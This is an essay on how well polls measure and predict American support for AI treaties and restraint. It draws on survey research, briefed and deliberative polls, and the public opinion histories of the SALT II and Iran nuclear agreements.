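These findings are all correlations, however. A respondent who says that America needs a strong military and then supports higher defence spending has almost answered the same question twice. She may also have formed the general belief from her feelings about a particular war. Two of her beliefs can also conflict, for example if an AI treaty would restrain a technology she fears but require her to trust a government she dislikes. The model can't predict her answer without knowing which belief she weighs more heavily.

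### Can the public be steadier than its members?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's 1992 book *The Rational Public* defended public opinion in another way. They accepted that individuals often give unreliable answers, but argued that the public as a whole has stable opinions and changes them sensibly in response to events. They used fifty years of American polls, including more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words. On more than half of these questions, overall opinion had not changed significantly.

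The argument relies on random errors cancelling out. Suppose 60% of people hold an opinion on a treaty, and the other 40% toss a coin to decide whether to say they support it. After an AI accident, support among people with opinions rises from 70% to 80%. Overall support rises from 62% to 68%, so the random answers shrink the measured change from 10 points to 6 but don't hide it.

If the 40% instead say "favour" nine times out of ten because the proposal sounds pleasant, overall support rises from 78% to 84%. The poll still shows the change but overstates support both times. Page and Shapiro's argument is therefore a better reason to trust a trend than a single figure such as 77%. They also recognised that leaders and news media can mislead the public, especially about foreign affairs. Such errors push many people in the same direction, so averaging can't remove them.

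The best AI evidence for their view is that opposition to data centres rose during 2026, while Americans' broader views of AI hardly moved. Opinion changed on the subject where people had events to react to. The Annenberg Public Policy Center mentions protests in dozens of states and decisions by New York and Texas to pause permits for large data centres. Nothing comparable has happened with AI treaties, so nobody knows whether opinion on them would respond as sensibly.

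### Which beliefs go with support for military AI?

The largest test of whether people derive their views on AI and security from broader beliefs is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The polling company Ipsos conducted the survey in January 2026, after the researchers had publicly registered their predictions.

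Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The mildest was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The researchers averaged the six ratings and estimated how strongly each general belief, also measured on a seven-point scale, predicted that average, holding the other beliefs constant.

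| Belief | Predicted effect on support | Change in support for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | Higher | +0.45 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | Higher | +0.17 |
| AI is dangerous for society | Lower | +0.10 |
| International rules and cooperation work | Lower | +0.10 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | Lower | −0.02 |
| Machines must never make life-and-death decisions | Lower | −0.01 |

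Someone who rated AI's benefits two points higher would support military AI about 0.9 points more, while someone two points more hawkish (readier to accept the use of force) would support it only about 0.3 points more. Hawkishness is the kind of posture Hurwitz and Peffley had in mind, but here people's view of the technology mattered more.

Respondents in every country also rated non-lethal uses above lethal ones and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. A moral objection to such machines made almost no difference to average support across the six uses, but clearly lowered support for that system. Random answers would not have produced this pattern. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, which suggests that Americans are not unusual in how they think about the subject.

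Surprisingly, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may want their own armed forces to have a dangerous technology because they expect rivals to use it. They also suggest that a high risk score partly measures how important people think AI is, or how much they know about it.

A more mundane possible explanation is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing or giving high ratings, because agreeing with most of the statements raised the score. This habit could make fear of AI, confidence in international rules and support for military AI rise together even if the beliefs were unrelated. The two clearest failed predictions in the table both went in that direction. If acquiescence explains much of the result, the measured link between belief in AI's benefits and support is probably a little too strong as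 well.

The survey also let people answer "cannot assess", but for the main analysis the researchers estimated those missing answers statistically. This is a reasonable way to study how beliefs fit together, but it is less useful for finding people without opinions, because it assigns them an answer. The researchers also conclude that everyday encounters with AI may shape views of military AI. However, their questions about benefits concerned matters such as economic growth and crisis management, and someone can expect AI to increase growth without ever having used a chatbot.

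### Does fear of AI lead people to want it slowed?

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who saw greater risks from AI were more likely to support both softer measures, such as slowing AI development, and stronger ones, such as banning some advanced systems.

People who trusted the government were also more likely to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to. This makes sense because regulation gives power to the government and takes some away from companies, so respondents can decide whether they favour it without knowing the details of a rule.

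Fear was therefore associated with support for slowing AI in one study and for military AI in the other. A person could easily hold both views. She might want every country to slow down, but want her own army to have AI if the others refuse. She would seem cautious or hawkish depending on whether she was asked only about a pause or only about weapons. Neither study included questions about what people would want if China agreed to restraint or if it refused, so they can't show how many people think this way.

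### China hawks who want a deal

Broader beliefs sometimes predict much less than you would expect from their labels. In May 2026, American Compass (2026), a group that wants to end sales of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans. The group classed 39% of them as "China hawks", meaning that they saw China as a rival or adversary, wanted to prevent Chinese investment in the United States and opposed selling AI chips to China.

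President Trump was about to meet President Xi in Beijing, and the survey asked whether he should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation or "take a hard line" that would further separate the two economies. Hawks preferred the deal by 55% to 24%. That result was awkward for American Compass, so the group's own interests are unlikely to explain it.

Someone could want to stop selling chips to China and start selling it more soybeans without contradicting themselves. "Try to get a deal" also sounds more attractive than "take a hard line", and some Republican hawks may have trusted Trump to negotiate a good one. Views of China did make a difference. Support for a deal fell steadily from 81% among people who gave no hostile answers to 55% among those who gave three, which is still a majority of the most hostile group.

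People also gave the three answers that defined a hawk together more often than chance would explain. About 61% of the sample called China a rival or adversary, 59% wanted to prevent Chinese investment, and the published scores imply that about 75% opposed chip sales. If these answers had been unrelated, 27% of people would have given all three (0.61 × 0.59 × 0.75) and 4% would have given none. Instead, 39% gave all three and 12% gave none.

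Many Americans therefore have a general view of China that influences their answers on particular policies. But about half the sample mixed friendly and hostile answers, so a pollster who knew only that someone saw China as an adversary would often guess their other answers wrong. Views on an AI agreement with China would be at least as hard to guess, because such an agreement involves both cooperation and control.

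### Pushing back against the first answer

If people derive their answers from a few general beliefs, a reason they had not considered could change those answers. Pollsters can test this by asking for an opinion, giving the respondent a reason against it, and then asking whether she still holds it.

In March 2017, the Kaiser Family Foundation asked Americans whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. Supporters then heard that some people would have to pay for benefits they did not use. Opponents heard that, without the rule, plans with maternity care would become unaffordable for some people who needed it. After hearing these arguments, 28% of supporters and 43% of opponents switched sides or no longer took one.

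American pollsters asked at least 287 questions of this kind between 1973 and early 2018. The share of people who switched from their first answer ranged from 2% to 86% and averaged 38%. Questions on world affairs and on military conflicts each averaged 37%. After controlling for other differences between the questions, people switched less on military conflicts and pensions, which are more familiar or more prominent subjects. People with strong opinions also seemed to switch less, though the evidence for this was weaker.

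Supporters of a proposal switched more often than opponents, by about ten percentage points, other things being equal. Some may have agreed at first only because agreeing was easy. Switching was also more common online and among people who had already heard other counterarguments. A statistical model predicted a switching rate of 60% for supporters of an unfamiliar proposal who were asked late in an online survey, after three earlier counterarguments. It predicted 21% for opponents on a military conflict who were asked early by an interviewer, with no earlier counterarguments.

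An AI treaty is unfamiliar, and most people start out in favour. If the average of 38% of the Maryland poll's supporters changed sides after hearing a counterargument, and no opponents became supporters, support would fall from 77% to 48%. If 38% of opponents also changed sides after hearing a counterargument, support would be 56%. These figures only show how much a typical counterargument could matter. More than half of the older questions were about healthcare, and a particular argument about AI might persuade hardly anyone or nearly everyone.

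A respondent who changes her answer after hearing a new argument may have had a real opinion and changed it for a good reason. Or she may have given in because the interviewer kept pressing her, and may return to her old view later. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a stubborn person may stick to an opinion she has only just formed.

### Briefings with arguments on both sides

A counterargument gives people only the case against their own answer. The Program for Public Consultation got the 77% figure from polls on an AI treaty that gave respondents no briefing, but it also runs "policymaking simulations", which are surveys that present both sides. Respondents read a briefing, rate how convincing they find arguments for and against a proposal, and then say whether they favour it. Experts from each side of the debate review the text beforehand.

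In February 2024 the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters in this way. Respondents read that some experts feared AI could escape human control and cause massive harm, and that others considered this neither realistic nor based on evidence. The proposed treaty would ensure people could always shut down large AI programs, and an international agency would inspect countries' projects. Majorities of both parties found the argument for the treaty convincing, and smaller majorities found the argument against it convincing. In the end, 77% favoured the treaty, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

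Later surveys by the Program for Public Consultation allow a rough comparison of briefed and unbriefed answers. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a second briefed survey, of 1,202 adults. In February 2026 the program asked 2,509 adults about short versions of several proposals without briefing them first.

| Proposal | Briefed, 2024 | Briefed, 2025 | Not briefed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
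| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | not asked | 77% |
| Treaty to ban autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Government tests for new AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 74% | not asked | 80% |

People who spent twenty minutes reading arguments gave much the same answers as people who read a single sentence. This is some of the best evidence that the answers people give after one sentence are not arbitrary. If support for a treaty came only from pleasant wording, a briefing that explained the inspections and made the case against them should have lowered that support.

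But the comparison is biased in favor of the short questions. The Program for Public Consultation chose its 2026 questions because the proposals had won support from both parties in earlier briefed surveys, according to *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). Proposals that people turned against after hearing the arguments would have been left out, so the table can't show how often a briefing reverses a first impression.

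The surveys also differed in year and sample, and neither briefed survey asked people for their view before presenting the arguments. Republican support for the AI treaty was seven points lower in the briefed survey than in the unbriefed one, but the arguments may not be the reason. Republican support for government tests was eight points higher in 2025 than in 2024 even though both of those surveys included briefings, so something else had changed, perhaps the party in the White House. To isolate the effect of a briefing, the program would have to give it to a random half of one sample.

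The 2025 survey has better evidence that people can accept an objection and keep their view. One argument against a treaty banning autonomous weapons was that such weapons could save lives, and that countries or terrorists who refused to sign, or who cheated, would gain an advantage: "We should not tie our arm behind our back." Sixty per cent of adults found this argument at least somewhat convincing, and 74% still favoured the treaty. At least 34% must therefore have done both (60 + 74 − 100), which is more than half of the 60%.

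Even so, "somewhat convincing" is a weak endorsement, and every argument in the survey got at least that from a majority. Some of the final support was also weak. In the end, 74% of adults favoured the weapons treaty, but only 66% had rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least 8% therefore favoured a treaty that they had rated as tolerable or worse.

Among people with a postgraduate degree, 87% favoured the weapons treaty, compared with 69% of those with no more than a high-school education. Independents were more likely than Democrats or Republicans to have heard little or nothing about the dangers of AI, and they were also less supportive. Education is only a rough guide to knowledge of arms control, but these differences are evidence against the idea that people favour such treaties only because they know too little about them.

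### What discussion adds

Reading arguments alone is still an artificial exercise. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Comparing the two surveys can show how people's views change when they have time to think.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports on a deliberative poll about AI chatbots in four countries. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT. Where users and non-users disagreed, non-users were generally more cautious. After the discussions, the two groups' views usually moved towards each other. If their first answers had simply expressed fixed beliefs about technology, the groups should have stayed as far apart as before.

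In a different deliberative poll, participants considered whether governments should use AI to place refugees, help unemployed people find work or inform parole decisions. They became more supportive overall as they learned about each use. Some of their early caution must have been a reaction to AI in general. Someone with views on machines but not on treaties would answer questions about AI treaties in the same way.

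More recent American projects have dealt more directly with regulation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the ideas in a Colorado consumer law. It compared 202 people from across the country who deliberated with a control group of 273 who did not. The control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of news stories, which could change everyone's opinions during the project. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about nine points between their final answers could be due to chance. A month later, Stanford University ran a forum with several technology companies in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf.

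These projects dealt with chatbots, consumer protection and AI agents, not treaties. People can draw on their own experience when they discuss a chatbot or a loan application. To discuss a treaty, they would have to rely much more on experts' claims about whether China could cheat, so the choice of experts might matter more.

### Sincere answers that can still change

Suppose the woman with no opinion on AI treaties strongly wants governments to control dangerous machines, and also distrusts China. Under Zaller and Feldman's model, a short question may bring only the first belief to mind, and a warning about cheating may then remind her of the second and change her answer. Both answers are sincere, and her beliefs haven't changed. Her first answer reflected what she wanted from a treaty, but it was a poor guide to the terms she would accept.

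A pollster could find out how common such people are by measuring fear of AI and distrust of China early in a survey, then asking about a treaty before and after raising the problem of cheating. If people derive their answers from these beliefs, treaty supporters who distrust China should switch to opposition far more often than those who trust it. If they answer at random, the two groups should switch at about the same rate.

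## What can these polls predict about support for restraint?

People use polls on AI restraint to predict four things: what a similar poll will find next month, what the public will think after a political fight over an actual treaty, how people will vote, and what governments will do. Polls predict the results of similar polls fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting the other three.

The Program for Public Consultation's surveys found 77% support for an AI treaty in both 2024 and 2026, so a similar poll next month should find about the same unless something dramatic happens. Surprises are still possible. In 2023, support for a six-month pause fell eight points within days.

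A real treaty would have specific members, costs and opponents. American politicians have not yet fought over a treaty to limit advanced AI, so the closest precedents come from nuclear arms control.

### SALT II: a popular idea and an unpopular treaty

The SALT II treaty, negotiated in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, set equal limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It then needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate.

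The idea of such a treaty was popular. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, reports that 77% of Americans favoured a new agreement to limit nuclear warheads and missiles in a March 1977 Louis Harris poll. In later Harris polls up to 1979, between 67% and 80% favoured one.

Support for the SALT II treaty was far lower than support for agreements to limit nuclear weapons in general. NBC News and the Associated Press asked about both in five surveys during 1979. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), a study of American opinion on arms control, reports that about 70% favoured such agreements throughout this period. The SALT II question asked whether people had "heard or read enough about it to have an opinion", and only those who said yes gave their view.

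| View of SALT II, whole sample | March | April/May | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not heard enough | 79% | 64% | 58% | 54% | 44% |
| Favour | 13% | 26% | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Oppose | 6% | 7% | 17% | 23% | 26% |
| Not sure | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% |

Platt describes a steep fall in support, from 72% in April to 43% in September. Those percentages cover only people who had heard enough to answer, who made up 36% of the sample in April and 46% in September. In the whole sample, support was almost the same in October as in the spring, while opposition had nearly quadrupled.

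Gallup's polls followed the same pattern. In March, 59% of Americans had heard or read about SALT II, and that group favored Senate ratification by 51% to 18%. By October, 81% had heard of it, and that larger group was split, with 34% in favor and 35% opposed. As shares of the whole public, support fell from about 30% to 28%, while opposition rose from about 11% to 28%.

The treaty therefore seems to have suffered mainly because people who formed an opinion during the debate tended to oppose it. In the NBC/AP surveys, the share who said they had not heard enough fell by 35 points between March and October, while support grew by 12 points and opposition by 20. But each survey used a new sample, so some supporters may have turned against the treaty while other people began to support it.

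Published figures on support for SALT II in March 1979 depended heavily on the question asked. The Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the treaty, commissioned a survey in which 8% strongly supported it and another 12% supported it despite finding it somewhat disappointing. A further 42%, whom campaigners on either side could have claimed, wanted more protection for the United States before they would be ready to support it. Nine percent strongly opposed it, and 30% didn't know enough to say.

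Polls that described SALT II's terms did not always find high support. The Roper Organization told people that the treaty would limit each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers, but also mentioned that it was controversial. Its president, Bud Roper, warned that only a plurality favoured the treaty, and Graham puts support at about 40% at its highest. Some people also distrusted the more favourable polls. *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, an attack on a Harris survey, complained that pollsters could write questions to get the results they wanted.

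After the November 1980 presidential election, Harris asked about arms limits in general and SALT II in the same poll. While 83% said an agreement to limit nuclear arms was vital, 64% agreed with President-elect Reagan that the country should scrap SALT II and start negotiations again. Someone who wanted a better treaty could reasonably hold both views, although Platt suspects that some people were rallying behind the new president. A forecaster who tracked only the general question about arms limits would have predicted the next poll very well but missed the treaty's collapse.

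The Maryland question about an AI treaty resembles Harris's general question, so support could stay near 77% even if Americans turned against a particular treaty.

Researchers disagree about why the debate went badly. Graham, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency during those years, blames a White House message full of technical detail. Opponents linked the treaty to an existing worry about Soviet strength. Platt thinks the administration undersold the treaty by presenting it as a modest step towards a better one. Neither explanation is based on an experiment, and Soviet actions abroad and cues from political leaders probably mattered too. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, 71% of Americans favoured asking the Senate to delay ratification.

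Americans had also become less content with matching Soviet strength. In July 1978, the largest group thought it was enough for the United States to be as strong as the Soviet Union. By October 1979, 49% thought the country had to be stronger, while 43% preferred equal strength. People who want America to lead could similarly object to an AI treaty that placed equal limits on America and China.

### The Iran agreement: three pollsters and three trends

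In July 2015 the United States, Iran and five other countries agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015) compares two polls from the following week. Pew's own poll, which did not describe the agreement's terms, found 33% in favour, 45% against and 22% with no opinion.

The Washington Post and ABC News told respondents that Iran would agree not to produce nuclear weapons, that international inspectors would monitor its facilities, and that sanctions would return if it cheated. Of those polled, 56% supported the deal, 37% opposed it, and 7% gave no opinion. Support was 41% among Republicans and 69% among Democrats, compared with 13% and 50% in Pew's poll, which didn't describe the deal. Without a description, more Republicans may have relied on the fact that President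 Obama had negotiated it.

Those were separate polls, but pollsters also found gaps between random halves of a single sample. The Washington Times (2015) reports that in an August poll by CNN and the research company ORC, half the respondents were asked about an agreement that would ease sanctions, restrict Iran's programme without ending it, and allow more inspections. They favoured it by 50% to 46%. The other half were asked about the actual deal, and 56% wanted Congress to reject it while 41% wanted Congress to approve it. With about 500 people in each half, that nine-point gap in support would be larger than chance normally produces. It may reflect the second question's mention of a real deal and of Congress, as well as its lack of a description.

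A later Post/ABC experiment changed only one sentence of the question. According to The Forward's *Just How Deeply Split Is Jewish Opinion on Iran Deal*, support was 45% to 44% when the question left out inspections and renewed sanctions, and 51% to 41% when it included them. The six-point rise in support could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the others.

The pollsters also disagreed about how opinion had moved during the summer:

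| Question | July | August | Late in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: names the agreement | 33% to 45% | | 21% to 49% |
| CNN/ORC: states its aim and asks whether Congress should approve it | 44% to 52% | 41% to 56% | 47% to 49% |
| Post/ABC: describes the terms, inspections and penalties | 56% to 37% | | 51% to 41% |

Support fell by 12 points in one series and by five in another, and rose by three in the third. Media Matters (2015), a group that monitors conservative media, emphasised the rise in the CNN figures. An opponent of the deal could just as fairly have cited the fall in the Pew figures.

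Pew's figures suggest that the Iran nuclear agreement lost more supporters than it gained opponents. According to Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015), disapproval rose by four points in six weeks, while the share with no opinion rose by eight. The share who had heard at least a little about the agreement fell from 79% to 69% over the same period, even though Congress was preparing to vote on it, so political fights in Washington may inform the public much less than politicians expect.

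The views of well-informed partisans hardly changed. Among Democrats who had heard a lot about the agreement, 74% approved in July and 76% in September. Among Republicans who had heard a lot, disapproval rose from 84% to 90%. For both groups, a July poll would have predicted their later views well.

Some answers were non-attitudes. In September, 30% of Pew's sample had heard nothing about the agreement, yet 31% of that group disapproved of it and 6% approved. They presumably leaned towards disapproval because the question mentioned Iran. An AI treaty has a more attractive name, so people who have heard nothing about it may lean towards approval.

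Other polls suggest that many more people had little information on which to base an opinion. In August, Monmouth University (2015) found that 41% were not sure whether Congress should approve the deal, including 45% of Democrats. In a poll reported in iMediaEthics' *Three of four Americans don’t know what Iran nuclear deal is*, 55% didn't know what the agreement was meant to accomplish. The Post/ABC question described the deal to respondents, so it measured support for a short summary that contained more than most Americans knew about the deal.

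Opinion on AI has not yet divided so sharply by party. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight areas. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who works on the survey, thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. If he is right, a poll taken before the parties choose sides on an AI treaty could be a poor predictor of opinion afterwards.

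### Correcting a topline

Suppose a poll finds 64% in favour of an AI treaty, but some respondents improvised their answers. Support among people who already had an opinion is:

(F − na) / (1 − n)

F is the reported share in favour, n is the share of respondents who improvise, and a is the share of improvisers who say yes. The formula subtracts n times a, the part of F that comes from improvisers, from F and then divides the result by the share of respondents who had an opinion.

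| Respondents who improvise (n) | Improvisers who say yes (a) | Calculation | Support among opinion-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | (0.64 − 0.15) / 0.70 | 70% |
| 30% | 80% | (0.64 − 0.24) / 0.70 | 57% |
| 50% | 80% | (0.64 − 0.40) / 0.50 | 48% |

The same 64% is therefore compatible with a large majority, a modest majority or a minority among people with opinions. Improvisers who split evenly make support in that group look weaker than it is. If they mostly say yes, they can produce a majority in the poll even when that group has none.

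Non-attitudes can also hide a majority. Suppose 46% of respondents favour an agreement with an unpopular country, but 40% of respondents improvise their answers. If only 30% of the improvisers say yes, because the rest dislike the sound of the agreement, support among those who hold an opinion is (0.46 − 0.12) / 0.60, or 57%.

A larger topline majority is harder to overturn. When more than half of the improvisers say yes, opinion-holders still have a majority in favour as long as n is less than (F − 0.5) / (a − 0.5). If 80% of improvisers say yes, the majority among opinion-holders in the 64% poll disappears once 47% of respondents improvise. In the Maryland poll, with 77% in favour, it disappears only once 90% improvise. Even if 90% of improvisers said yes, more than two-thirds of the Maryland sample would have to be improvising to eliminate that majority.

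Nobody knows n or a exactly. Pew's Iran poll gives a partial check, because people who had heard nothing about the agreement must have improvised their answers. Among everyone who took a side in September, 30% approved. About 16% of them had heard nothing, and 16% of that group approved. The formula puts approval among the rest at 33%, close to the 32% calculated from Pew's figures for people who had heard of the agreement. The correction is small because few people admitted to having heard nothing. Many who had heard "a little" may have improvised too.

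Even perfectly correcting a poll for non-attitudes would not make it a forecast of later opinion. In 1979, NBC and AP removed many non-attitudes from their polls on the SALT II arms treaty by asking people whether they had heard enough to have an opinion. Among those who had, 72% favoured the treaty in the spring, but only 45% did in October. The spring figure may have been accurate for people who had an opinion at the time, but it left out nearly two-thirds of the public, many of whom formed one later.

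A forecast also has to estimate how the improvisers will eventually decide. In the middle row of the table, 70% of people have opinions and 57% of them favour the treaty, which gives it 40 points of support. Suppose the other 30% split as the SALT II surveys suggest, with 12 in favour for every 20 against. They would add about 11 points, so support for the treaty would fall from 64% to 51% by the end of the debate, even if nobody with an opinion changed sides.

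That ratio comes from one treaty with a Cold War enemy, so it is only an illustration. An AI accident during the debate could push most undecided people towards a treaty instead.

### Would people vote on it?

Two surveys from 1979 gave senators very different impressions of how much SALT II would matter in elections. In June, CBS News and the New York Times asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a presidential candidate who supported the treaty. According to Graham's collection of polls, 48% said more likely, 17% said less likely and 22% said it would make no difference.

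The Committee on the Present Danger's survey asked what people would do if one of their senators voted against the treaty. Sixty-one percent said the vote wouldn't make much difference and they would judge the senator's overall record. Another 18% said they would be inclined or determined to oppose the senator at the next election, while 14% said they would lean towards supporting the senator or definitely support them. A senator who believed these answers would have expected to lose very little support by voting no.

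The committee had an obvious interest in that result, and mentioning the senator's overall record made the treaty easy to dismiss. But the CBS question made it easy to overstate the treaty's importance, because people who liked the treaty could say "more likely" even if they would never choose a candidate on that basis. In the same poll, 64% said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured wage and price controls.

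Reagan opposed SALT II and won the 1980 election, even though nearly half of voters had said they would reward support for the treaty. Voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates, so his win doesn't prove they had turned against arms control. Since so few Americans put AI among their leading issues, their answers about whether an AI treaty would affect their vote probably exaggerate its effect in the same way.

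### What would governments do?

Senate rules were a better guide to the fate of the two agreements than public opinion was. SALT II needed 67 votes, so 34 senators could block it. Gallup found about as many supporters as opponents a few months before the invasion of Afghanistan, but the Senate did not ratify the treaty after the invasion.

The veto process favored supporters of the Iran agreement. Obama had promised to veto any resolution against it. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override him, as The Forward's *Americans Split on Iran Deal, Poll Says* explained. By September, 41 senators supported the deal, more than enough to sustain a veto. The agreement survived although only 21% of Americans approved of it in Pew's poll.

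Governments can also comply with an agreement they never ratify. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Reagan agreed to comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did the same. An informal AI agreement could likewise take effect without a broad public majority, but a later president could abandon it more easily than a ratified treaty. President Trump, for example, withdrew from the Iran agreement in 2018.

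Graham offers a rule for when public opinion affects arms control. Support below 50% rarely influences decisions, and a popular president can defy a majority of 50% to 59%. Support of 60% to 69% can overcome opposition from powerful officials. At 70% or more, opponents hesitate to challenge a policy. By this rule, the 77% support for an AI treaty would be almost impossible to resist.

The rule's usefulness depends on which poll question it is applied to. SALT II had over 70% support as a general idea, but much less as a treaty. Graham argues that support for talks kept arms control on the government's agenda, while support for the treaty decided whether it could pass. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration put arms control aside, a large movement for a nuclear freeze followed, and the administration returned to negotiations. Polls showing general support for an AI treaty may therefore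 be more useful for predicting whether a government will start talks than whether it can get the result ratified. AI polls may predict even the start of talks less well than arms control polls did, because almost every American knew what a nuclear weapon was, and many have only a vague idea of the AI systems a treaty would cover.

### Opinion that has not woken up yet

A government might pursue restraint even if hardly anyone demands it, because it fears latent opinion, as President Kennedy did over Vietnam. Latent opinion emerges once an issue becomes live, and the American political scientist V. O. Key described it as "hibernating", according to Rottinghaus. Politicians have good reason to worry about it, because voters often judge a decision by its results. If a senator blocked AI safety rules and a disaster followed, she could not defend herself by pointing out that few voters had cared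 about AI when she blocked them.

Zaller gives an example of how quickly opinion can change when a threat becomes real. In 1988, 18% of Americans said the United States should send troops to Saudi Arabia if Iran attacked it. Two years later Iraq invaded neighbouring Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, and at least 75% favoured sending troops. The people polled in 1988 could not have known how they would feel during a crisis.

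Zaller thinks politicians understand this. In late 2002, polls suggested that most Americans opposed invading Iraq without United Nations support, yet House Democrats in difficult races voted to authorise war. Zaller argues that they expected voters to punish them for weakness once Republicans attacked them, regardless of the polls. Some may have supported the war for other reasons, so their votes don't prove that they were following latent opinion.

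Zaller suggests that voters react strongly to news of a threat, want an aggressive response, and punish leaders who seem weak. This rule could predict support for either restraint or an AI race. If an AI system caused many deaths, voters might want such systems shut down. If China used AI to gain a military advantage, they might want more powerful systems built as fast as possible. A politician who wants to anticipate public opinion has to guess which of these events will happen first.

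### Can organised opponents defeat a majority?

A majority that cares only a little may lose to a minority that cares a lot. Zaller argues that American parties depend on interest groups and activists who want particular policies, and that parties have no reason to adopt a policy just because voters like it. Companies that would lose money under an AI treaty would have lobbyists, donations and detailed objections, while most of the 77% who favour a treaty have never asked a politician for one.

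Polling on the Iran agreement shows that the smaller side can have more people who feel strongly. When the Post/ABC question didn't mention inspections, 45% supported the deal and 44% opposed it, but 32% were strongly opposed and only 24% were strongly in favour. If everyone with strong feelings, and no one else, had written to their senators, 57% of the letters would have opposed the deal.

Supporters can also be hard to mobilise because they want different things. Platt reports that presenting SALT II as a small step weakened its appeal to sympathetic interest groups and to senators such as George McGovern and William Proxmire, who might otherwise have backed it. An AI treaty could have the same problem if people who want a ban on superintelligent AI see no point in fighting for inspections of data centres.

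Still, organised opponents do not always win or control public opinion. They failed to stop the Iran agreement in 2015. Graham estimates that campaigners against SALT II moved support by ten points at most, and notes that Americans had begun to favour a stronger defence before these groups organised. The campaigners may have been more successful at convincing politicians that they had changed the public's mind. An AI treaty that started with 77% support would still be in a strong position after losing ten points, but the same loss could easily defeat one that started at 57%.

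### Checks that make a forecast more credible

A pollster who wants to predict opinion after a treaty fight should state the treaty's likely costs in the question. A writer in National Review objected that the Post/ABC description of the Iran deal left out the billions of dollars Iran would regain. The objection is fair, but a question that mentioned the money and left out the inspectors would have been just as misleading. For an AI treaty, the costs might include slower progress in medicine, foreign inspectors in American data centres, and the risk of China cheating. If experts disagree about a cost, the pollster could show different estimates to randomly assigned groups of respondents.

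The poll should also offer a no-opinion option, because a campaign is most likely to win over people who are undecided. NBC and AP's question about whether people had heard enough is a demanding version of this option. A pollster could give it to half of the sample and give the other half only a choice between "favour" and "oppose". The difference between the halves would give a rough range for n in the formula, though some people with opinions would also choose not to answer.

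Measuring how strongly people hold a view takes more than one question. In September 1981, the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly and White found that 64% of Americans favoured reopening arms talks with the Soviet Union. That year, the firm also asked people to rate how firmly they held their position on a six-point scale, and 40% chose the highest rating, meaning they would stick with it "no matter what". But more than a third rarely or never discussed the subject with friends or family, and about a quarter felt they definitely needed more information. People may overestimate how firm their views are when nobody has challenged them. An AI poll could add a small test of commitment, such as asking respondents whether the pollster may send their answer to their senator.

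Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show what a treaty's new opponents had previously thought, which the SALT II surveys could not. If an AI treaty seems likely, researchers should conduct these interviews before the government announces its terms, during the debate and after the vote. The first round should come early because nobody can reliably reconstruct people's earlier opinions once the debate has begun.

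Respondents should also hear the best arguments from both sides, in random order, and answer again. Testing only one argument at a time can be misleading. In Harris's October 1979 poll, 70% agreed that the Senate should ratify SALT II if military leaders were confident of detecting a Soviet build-up, but 50% agreed that it should not, because the Russians would probably break their side of the bargain. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

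The Committee on the Present Danger told people in its survey that by 1985 Soviet missiles would be ten times better than American ones at destroying protected military targets. This made 48% of them more inclined to oppose the treaty and 18% more inclined to support it. Some of the 18% may have thought that a growing threat made limits more urgent, while others may not have followed the question. Pollsters who test arguments about an AI treaty should therefore ask people to explain in their own words why they changed their minds.
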